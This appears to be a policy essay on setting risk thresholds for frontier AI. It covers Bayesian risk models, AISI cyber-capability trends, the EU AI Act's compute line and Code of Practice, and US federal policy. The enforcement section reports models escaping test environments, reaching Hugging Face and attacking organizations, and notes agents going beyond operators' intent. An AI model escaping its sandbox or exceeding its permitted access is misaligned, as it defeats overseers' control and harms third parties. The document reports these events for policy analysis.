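Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to replace such wording with probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors, with arrows showing which factors influence which others. Risk analysts already use the method for ship collisions and chemical accidents, which are too rare to provide much data.

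The analyst first breaks the threshold down into factors, called nodes, and gives each a small number of possible states. The paper uses phishing as its example, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. The nodes in this example include how well AI writes such messages, how well email filters work and whether an employee opens a malicious email.

Next, the analyst draws arrows from causes to effects. The quality of the message and the strength of the filter both affect whether the employee opens the message, so an arrow runs from each to that outcome. The arrows make the analyst's assumptions visible, so a critic can point to a missing factor or a doubtful connection.

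The analyst then adds the probabilities. A node with no arrows leading into it needs only a starting estimate, called a prior. Every other node needs a table of its probabilities under each combination of the factors that influence it. These numbers can come from model tests, crime records or experts. The analyst can treat an expert's estimate as a small sample of data, sized to reflect the expert's confidence, so that real observations gradually outweigh it.

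When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, the analyst enters it at the relevant node and software recalculates the rest of the network. The calculation also works backwards, so if attacks start to succeed more often, the software raises the probability of the conditions that would explain the increase. The last node gives the probability of the outcome the regulator cares about, to compare with a limit.

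The phishing evidence shows why the network needs nodes for defence as well as attack. In one experiment cited in the paper, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, about the same as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. But the same study found that an AI model could detect 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A capability threshold based only on the click rates would overstate the danger to a company with good filters.

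The paper's network is only an example and does not estimate the real risk from phishing. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of relevant information, but no standard way to turn test results into the probabilities a network needs.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator allows a new model to add no more than $100 million a year to the expected harm from cyberattacks on a country's companies. There are 1,000 serious attempts a year, and a successful one causes $5 million of harm on average. Half of the targets have weak defences and half have strong ones.

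The main uncertainty is whether the model can carry out a complete attack with little human help. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on this ability and on the target's defences:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the ability | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Model has the ability | 10% | 2% | 6% |

A model that lacks the ability gives attackers no useful help, so 2% is also the success rate without it. The expected harm without the model is therefore:

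1,000 × 2% × $5 million = $100 million a year

Before any tests, experts put the chance that the model has the ability at 20%. The prior chance that an attempt succeeds is:

(80% × 2%) + (20% × 6%) = 2.8%

This gives an expected harm of $140 million. The model adds $40 million, which is within the limit.

The model then passes a test. Of the models that have the ability, 90% would pass, but so would 15% of those that lack it, because the test is easier than a real attack. Imagine 1,000 models like this one. Of the 200 with the ability, 180 pass. Of the 800 without it, 120 pass. So 180 of the 300 models that pass have the ability, and the probability rises from 20% to 60%. The chance that an attempt succeeds becomes:

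(40% × 2%) + (60% × 6%) = 4.4%

The expected harm is now $220 million, of which the model adds $120 million. This crosses the threshold, so the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards, restrict access or delay the release. If the model had failed the test, the probability that it has the ability would have fallen to about 3%, and the added harm would have fallen to about $6 million.

The verdict is fragile. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others:

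| Changed assumption | Added harm per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | Above the limit |
| 30% of models without the ability pass the test, instead of 15% | $86 million | Below |
| 90% of targets have strong defences, instead of half | $48 million | Below |
| A successful attack causes $1 million of harm | $24 million | Below |
| A successful attack causes $10 million of harm | $240 million | Above |
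| Restricted access halves the added harm | $60 million | Below |

Every row uses the same model and test result. The range for harm is realistic. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, so a regulator that relied on reported crime would set its baseline far too low.

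The last row uses the same paper's method of multiplying the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases its model. The factor is one for public access through the company's servers and less than one for access limited to selected customers. It can be more than one if the company publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards.

A regulator could still use this calculation if it fixed the assumptions in advance. With the original numbers, the added harm is $200 million multiplied by the probability that the model has the ability, so a model reaches the limit when that probability is 50%. Developers would know which test results put a model above 50%, and they could challenge the assumptions before a release depended on them.

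### What current tests measure

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the most detailed tests of cyber ability. Its researchers estimate how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, then calculate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Three months before the February estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded even the faster trend. In September, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), rounded the 4.7-month figure to five months in *Artificial intelligence update*, while informing Parliament of incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what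 their operators intended.

Other researchers have found a similar pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, using a 50% success rate. METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

This speed is a problem for anyone who wants to write a test score into law. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows from 16 minutes to about nine hours in two years, and a bill can take that long to pass and take effect. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast, but even much slower growth would soon make a fixed score obsolete.

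The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. Only six took human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the maximum length of task they can complete. The published figures therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same models.

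AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its earlier ranges were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in. The two models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by the UK's cyber security agency, NCSC, warns that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

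These results weaken one of the criticisms that Jackson and colleagues made in January. They thought the automated takeover of a network with state-of-the-art protection was improbable at the time, and feared that companies were paying it too much attention. By December, models could break into a better-defended network without human help.

### From a test score to harm in the world

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the right way to find out what they can do. In a Bayesian network, the result would greatly raise the probability that a model can carry out an attack. The expected harm also depends on how well the safeguards work in public use, how many criminals would try to get round them, and how quickly real defenders would respond, and the result would provide no evidence on any of these.

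*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why these gaps are hard to fill. Crime records rarely show whether an attacker used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, researchers will also find it harder to observe what attackers could do without it, so they will lose the baseline for measuring uplift.

Risk is also hard to estimate because an AI model's abilities tend to improve together. Suppose an attack has three steps and an AI model has a 50% chance of being able to do each one. If the three abilities are independent, the chance that it can do all three is one in eight. If a model that can do one step can always do the others, the chance is one in two. Most current risk models assume independence, which in the second case would make the risk look a quarter of its true size. Correcting this takes a lot of data, because a risk model with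 ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related.

Risk models also cover only the scenarios their creators thought of, so their totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. A minimum is useful for comparing two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe, because the missing scenarios could push the total over the limit.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

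Many companies avoid estimating total harm by considering only marginal risk, the risk a new model adds relative to a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers use very different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Two companies could therefore honestly report a small marginal risk for the same model while comparing it with different baselines.

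A baseline that moves with each release can also let increases below the threshold add up. Suppose the $100 million limit applies to each model compared with the one before it, and five models in a row each add $90 million. None crosses the threshold, but together they add $450 million a year. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They mention that European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but prevents this buildup by requiring the new system to be no riskier overall.

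The baseline moves quickly in cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If a company compares its new model with what attackers can already download, an ability that counted as dangerous in January may be part of the baseline by summer. The comparison correctly shows that withholding one more model would achieve little, but it leaves out the increase in total risk, which a government has to deal with whichever company caused it.

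Jackson and colleagues therefore criticize comparisons with earlier AI models and favour human or non-AI baselines. Evidence about attacks without AI is becoming scarcer, so a regulator that wanted such a baseline would need to preserve the older data. It could still report the marginal risk separately to help decide whether restricting a particular model is worthwhile.

### Proposed remedies

The workshop's participants wanted tests designed around particular attack scenarios, because general scores are hard to connect to specific harms. Researchers could also check individual parts of a risk model, even if nobody can test the whole. For example, uplift trials can confirm or correct one of the model's probabilities.

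*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also recommends using several risk models with different assumptions. A regulator can be more confident when their results agree, and can learn which assumption matters most when they don't. Modellers would keep a list of their assumptions and the evidence for each, and revise them when a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack appears. Some participants wanted developers to produce the first risk model and independent evaluators to challenge it. An organization that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer.

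For a legal threshold, the choice between cautious and moderate assumptions matters as much as the method. The workshop paper suggests that enforcing thresholds may require conservative, upper-bound estimates. In the worked example, a cautious regulator would assume $10 million of harm per attack and stop the model, while a regulator using the lowest figure would allow it. More data would narrow the gap, but deciding how much harm a society accepts would remain what Jackson and colleagues call "a societal, not statistical, challenge".

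### Why legislators fell back on compute

These problems probably explain much of the appeal of compute thresholds, since the usual formula for training compute needs only two inputs. In the small invented example, the regulator needed ten estimates, all of which a developer could dispute, before it could compare anything with its limit: the prior, two pass rates for the test, four success rates, the share of targets with weak defences, the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

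But that formula omits much of what matters for cyberattacks. AISI found that models perform better on its ranges when they can use more tokens, up to at least 100 million per attempt, and training compute does not include the computation used to process those tokens. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a range that no model had solved before, although a compute threshold would probably have treated both versions alike. Even so, legislators could put a compute threshold into law without waiting for better risk models.

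## The European Union: a compute line written into law

The European Union put a compute threshold into its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training computation largely determines which developers must assess and reduce the gravest risks. The Act does not specify how much of that risk is acceptable. Developers decide this themselves, mostly under a code of practice, and answer to the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

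### How the presumption works

The chapter has two levels. The lower level generally starts at 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a news report on the Commission's 2025 guidelines. Above that, the company that puts a model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must keep technical documentation and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, among other duties in Article 53. These duties apply to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

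Article 51 creates the upper level, for models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The annotated copy of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights.

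Under the presumption, the provider of a model above the line has to persuade the Commission that the model does not belong in the upper level. Article 52 lets the provider submit arguments when it notifies the Commission, but it can succeed only "exceptionally". The arguments must concern what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. A model that performs poorly despite taking a great deal of computation to train might therefore be exempted, but good safeguards would not exempt a very capable model. The provider has to meet the stricter duties while the Commission considers its case.

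The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, but it has to justify doing so. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of independent scientists. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria: the model's number of parameters, training data, training computation, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

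The duty to notify also applies below the compute threshold. Article 52 refers to a model's capabilities as well as its training compute, so a developer would have to report a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP if it matched the best in the world. But the developer would first have to conclude, without a numerical threshold to go by, that its own model was among the most advanced.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission would use a delegated act, a kind of EU rule that is much faster to adopt than a new law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

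### The reasons for 10^25

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. In Recital 111, they called training computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and observed that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. By then it would be too late to begin a risk assessment. Companies can estimate computation earlier because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, they plan their training runs and allocate the computation in advance.

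These reasons explain why the Act uses computation, but not why the threshold is set where it is. The Commission explained the level in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. The aim was to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, and the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros. A threshold that high would not affect small European companies, which was important in the negotiations because France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for such models.

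The EU's legislators set the 10^25 threshold below the largest models of the day, without deriving it from an estimate of harm. British aviation regulators, by contrast, derived their number from an accident rate. The EU's approach is a reasonable way to set a scoping threshold.

### One model's path through the Act

The model from the first section has 400 billion parameters and would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose a Californian company approves its budget on 1 March 2027, starts training on 1 April and plans to sell access in Europe.

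The company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. The company learns this when it approves the budget, so the notice is due by 15 March, before training begins. If the run takes 53 days, the model will cross 10^25 FLOP in the middle of April. The notice must include information showing that the threshold will be met, which in practice means the company's estimate of the computation.

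Article 55 adds four duties. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's development. It must track and report serious incidents, and it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorized releases and theft, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data.

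Suppose the June tests show that the model can find and exploit flaws in common hospital software. The company trains it to refuse requests to do this, adds a filter that blocks suspicious requests, and limits the full version to security firms it has vetted. The company then tests the model again, finds the remaining risk acceptable by its own criteria, and releases the model in July.

In September, criminals get round the filter and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The company has to tell the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities what happened and how it might correct the problem. The Act requires this "without undue delay" and gives no number of days. The Code of Practice does, counting from when the company learns that its model was involved:

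| What the incident led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company would send an update at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because the Commission depends on companies to report incidents it may not otherwise discover.

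### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Article 55 obliges a provider to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains a procedure for deciding this. Signing the code is voluntary. Until a formal European standard exists, Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

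A signatory first writes a safety framework, as the companies at Seoul promised to do. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. In the example, the deadline would be 12 April, while the model is still training. The signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The framework must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for other dangers. The ministers at Seoul had left out cyberattacks.

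For each of the four risks, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the company to define "systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though they may also use its propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. The company must then describe how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify that method.

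For cyberattacks, the Californian company might write three tiers:

- Tier 1: the model can explain known attacks.
- Tier 2: it completes, in at least half of its attempts, hacking tasks that take an expert a full working day.
- Tier 3: it takes over a well-defended test network without human help.

The company might accept a tier 2 model if outside testers fail to get past its safeguards in 200 hours, and accept a tier 3 model only for vetted customers. All these figures are invented, and the Code contains none. It does require a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. The company might therefore treat the model as tier 3 even if it took over the test network in only one attempt out of 50.

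Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again before it proceeds.

### How much the company decides

The law and the Code divide the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which models the strict rules cover | Legislators, through the 10^25 line, and the Commission, through designation |
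| Which dangers to assess | The Code names four, and the company adds others it identifies |
| Where the tiers lie | The company |
| Whether a model has reached a tier | The company, usually with outside evaluators |
| How much risk is acceptable | The company, which must justify its criteria |
| Whether to overrule the company | The Commission |

Companies therefore still set the actual risk thresholds. Two signatories could set very different tiers for the same danger and both follow the Code, as long as each could justify its choice. But the requirement that tiers be "measurable" should rule out undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which many company frameworks rely on.

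Even so, the Code is much stricter than the promises made in Seoul. An official can read the whole framework and ask why a tier lies where it does. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Most importantly, the Commission can disagree with the company, because Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself and Article 93 allows it to require mitigations if that evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. If the Commission used these powers often, its decisions would gradually show where the acceptable level of risk lies, much as court rulings clarify a vague statute.

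The Code also conflicts with Anthropic's argument, in its revised policy of February 2026, that it could not commit alone to the strictest safeguards. Measure 4.2 has no exception for what competitors do. A signatory might try to add such an exception through its acceptance criteria, for example by accepting a risk that a rival's model already poses. The AI Office would then have to decide whether that criterion was appropriate.

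Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories of the Code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list. The Commission counts most of the relevant providers as signatories in an official answer, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The missing signatures matter less than they did at Seoul, since Meta and Chinese companies that sell such models in the EU have the same legal duties as other providers. But the Commission has to judge their compliance without an agreed procedure.

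### A proxy that ages

Critics of compute thresholds object that a fixed number loses its meaning as training methods improve. Suppose that the computation needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months. Over the 28 months from August 2024 to December 2026 it would halve three and a half times:

10^25 ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP

A developer could then match the capability of a model trained with exactly the threshold amount of computation when the Act came into force, using less than a tenth of that computation. The developer would have no automatic duty to notify anyone.

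As chips improve, training at 10^25 FLOP also becomes cheaper, so more companies cross the line with models that are far from the most advanced. Each company then has to carry out the full risk assessment or argue that its model is an exception.

The legislators foresaw both problems. Article 51 mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend the threshold, but these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the purpose is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it if the purpose is to single out the few most advanced models. The Act contains both aims, because it defines the class by comparison with the best models but justifies the duties by the harm those models could do. In its 2024 answers, the Commission leaned towards the second aim and expected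 the group of models to change with the state of the art and as society adapts. It has not yet changed the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

### Computation after training

The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses while working on a task, and that computation made a clear difference in AISI's cyber tests. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could therefore outperform one above it.

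The Commission's guidelines deal with part of this. Because they count the computation used for fine-tuning and synthetic data, a developer can't stay below the line by moving work from the main training run to a later stage. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider itself if its changes take more than a third of the original training computation (1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the model in the example). Much smaller changes can remove a model's safeguards, so the rule would miss some of the most dangerous modifications. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

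The guidelines do not require computation from ordinary use to count towards the threshold. To take account of it, the Commission has to rely on its power to designate models, which can consider capability evaluations, user numbers and access to tools. This works legally because the threshold only ever created a presumption, but in practice it gives up the main advantage of using computation, which is that nobody has to measure what a model can do. In 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre was working on better ways to classify models, but training computation is still the only numerical test in Article 51.

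The case for keeping the compute threshold is that its errors can be corrected. A provider can contest a mistaken inclusion, and this will probably work well because the provider has a strong incentive to do so. The Commission can also designate a model that should be covered but falls below the threshold, though this depends on officials noticing a model that its developer has not reported.

### Enforcement in late 2026

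The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), require a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

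A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the timetable in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高 [Gao], 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027, and until August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. They did not delay enforcement against the providers of general-purpose models.

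The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. It soon went further, and on 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

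By then the office had a difficult case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organizations. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

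Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes the questions. They concerned the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, the changes each company had made to its practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation and said it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January.

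An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption covers the escapes. But Article 55 refers to risks that stem from a model's "development", and Recital 115 refers to serious incidents that its development causes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

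If the exemption prevails, a company will still have to tell the Commission about a model before training it, but the Commission could do little about an accident during the tests that follow, when developers may switch off safeguards to find out what the model can do. The Code narrows this gap because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development. It is uncertain, however, whether the Commission could punish a company for breaking that promise if the law exempts the activity.

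The AI Office also has few people to check what companies report. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate that the AI safety unit had about 40 in the autumn. In November, a group of civil society organizations, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the evaluation results that place a model in a tier and the computation that brings it under the strict rules.

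## The United States government: a threshold set, withdrawn and debated again

President Biden set a US compute threshold by executive order in October 2023, before the EU's became law. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. Since then the federal government has relied mainly on agreements with companies. In September 2026 six developers signed an accord with Trump that calls for audits but sets no level of unacceptable risk. Members of Congress have responded with three proposals that would let the government block a model.

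### The 2023 company commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O’Brien considered it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the commitments, sets a threshold for which models are covered but gives no number. Promises about particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of that frontier. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the promises now cover nearly every large model that a leading developer releases. If it refers to the time of each new model's release, they cover only a model more powerful than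 everything already on the market, and not one that matches the best rival.

For the models covered, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming (adversarial testing) for misuse, risks to society and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. They did not commit to holding back a model on the basis of any test result.

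The companies and the White House both treated the promises as temporary. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that an executive order and bipartisan legislation would follow. The order came three months later, but Congress never passed the legislation, so by their own wording the promises should still apply.

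### The three lines in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing the most capable models, or intended to. The department was to define which models and computing clusters counted. Until it did, three numbers applied:

| What the line measured | Value | Who had to report |
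|---|---|---|
| Training computation for most models | More than 10^26 operations | The developer |
| Training computation for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | The developer |
| Peak speed of a computing cluster in one data centre, with fast links between machines | 10^20 operations per second | The company that owned or built it |

The cluster line matched the first model line fairly well. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so a cluster at the line would contain about 100,000 of them. Running at half its peak speed, it would reach the model line in:

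10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 10^20) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

An official with a list of such clusters would therefore have known which companies could train a reportable model within a month.

The general threshold was higher than the computation used to train any model known at the time. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. The White House's threshold would cover the next generation of models, while the EU's, which was ten times lower, covered some that already existed.

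Biological sequence data means the letters of DNA, RNA or proteins. Models trained on it can help design new biological molecules, but they are much smaller than general-purpose models, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed them all. A thousand H100s at half speed reach 10^23 operations in a little over two days, which a well-funded start-up can afford. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the lower threshold. The 10^23 threshold did not apply to a chatbot that learned biology from textbooks, because most of its training data was ordinary text. The order contains no calculation that connects either threshold to a probability of harm.

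The computation lines stood in for a definition based on capabilities. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
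- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

Seven months later, the ministers in Seoul used examples very similar to the first and third and left out the second. The US definition was based on what a model could do without safeguards, so a model still met it if its developer had added them.

### What the order could and could not compel

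A company above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the training process and the model weights, who possessed the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. The department could not stop the training or the release. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a company whose model crosses the compute threshold must reduce the model's risks and, in the worst case, can be made to recall it.

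The law behind the order limited it in this way. The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, allows the president to demand information from industry for national defence. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer compared with the EU's, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Republicans and business groups complained that Biden was using a wartime supply law to regulate a civilian technology. His administration could reply that the order only required companies to provide information, including about AI systems' ability to make weapons.

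The Act let Biden move quickly, because Congress had already granted the power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a lasting rule under which companies above the threshold of 10^26 operations would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, but had not finished it when the administration changed.

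### The revocation and a second lost threshold

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, the White House said the order's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and threatened private innovation and American leadership in AI. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

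The government withdrew the threshold shortly before a public model probably crossed it for the first time. According to Epoch AI's estimates, that model was probably Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 and trained with more than 10^26 operations. Supporters and opponents of the threshold therefore have no case to cite in which it revealed a danger or delayed a model.

The Biden administration had left another rule with the same threshold. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export-control rule issued in January 2025, required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The threshold could rise over time, because the rule exempted any closed model less capable than the best model whose weights were already public. The rule also had more force than the executive order, because the government could refuse a licence.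 In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. California and New York later put the 10^26 figure into their own laws.

An executive order suited a government that wanted to experiment with a threshold, but any later president could quickly revoke it. The EU's threshold is harder to remove, although the Commission can adjust it. That durability is a drawback if the threshold is wrong, and in 2023 nobody could say with much confidence that 10^26 operations was right.

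### Testing agreements and an export-control directive

The government continued to test models after it gave up its threshold. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

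Such agreements provide one part of a threshold, which is measurement by an outside body. The government gets evidence about a model, but the company still decides how to respond. If the centre's staff found that a model gave a novice serious help with a pathogen, they could warn the developer and other agencies, but they could not point to a published result above which the developer had agreed to stop.

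In June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive, after which Anthropic suspended access to new models. This was a much more forceful intervention than Biden's order, which could only have required a report. But export-control law lets the government stop a model without defining a threshold. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence without writing a rule for everyone. Unless officials also publish the finding behind such a directive, other developers cannot tell which ability or test result would bring the same treatment, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats similar models alike. The abandoned export rule of 2025 was cruder, but any developer could have calculated whether it applied.

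The president also issued a new executive order that month, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Khan (2026) writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the next day, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft of a Great American AI Act in the House of Representatives. By mid-July, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published their own plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role.

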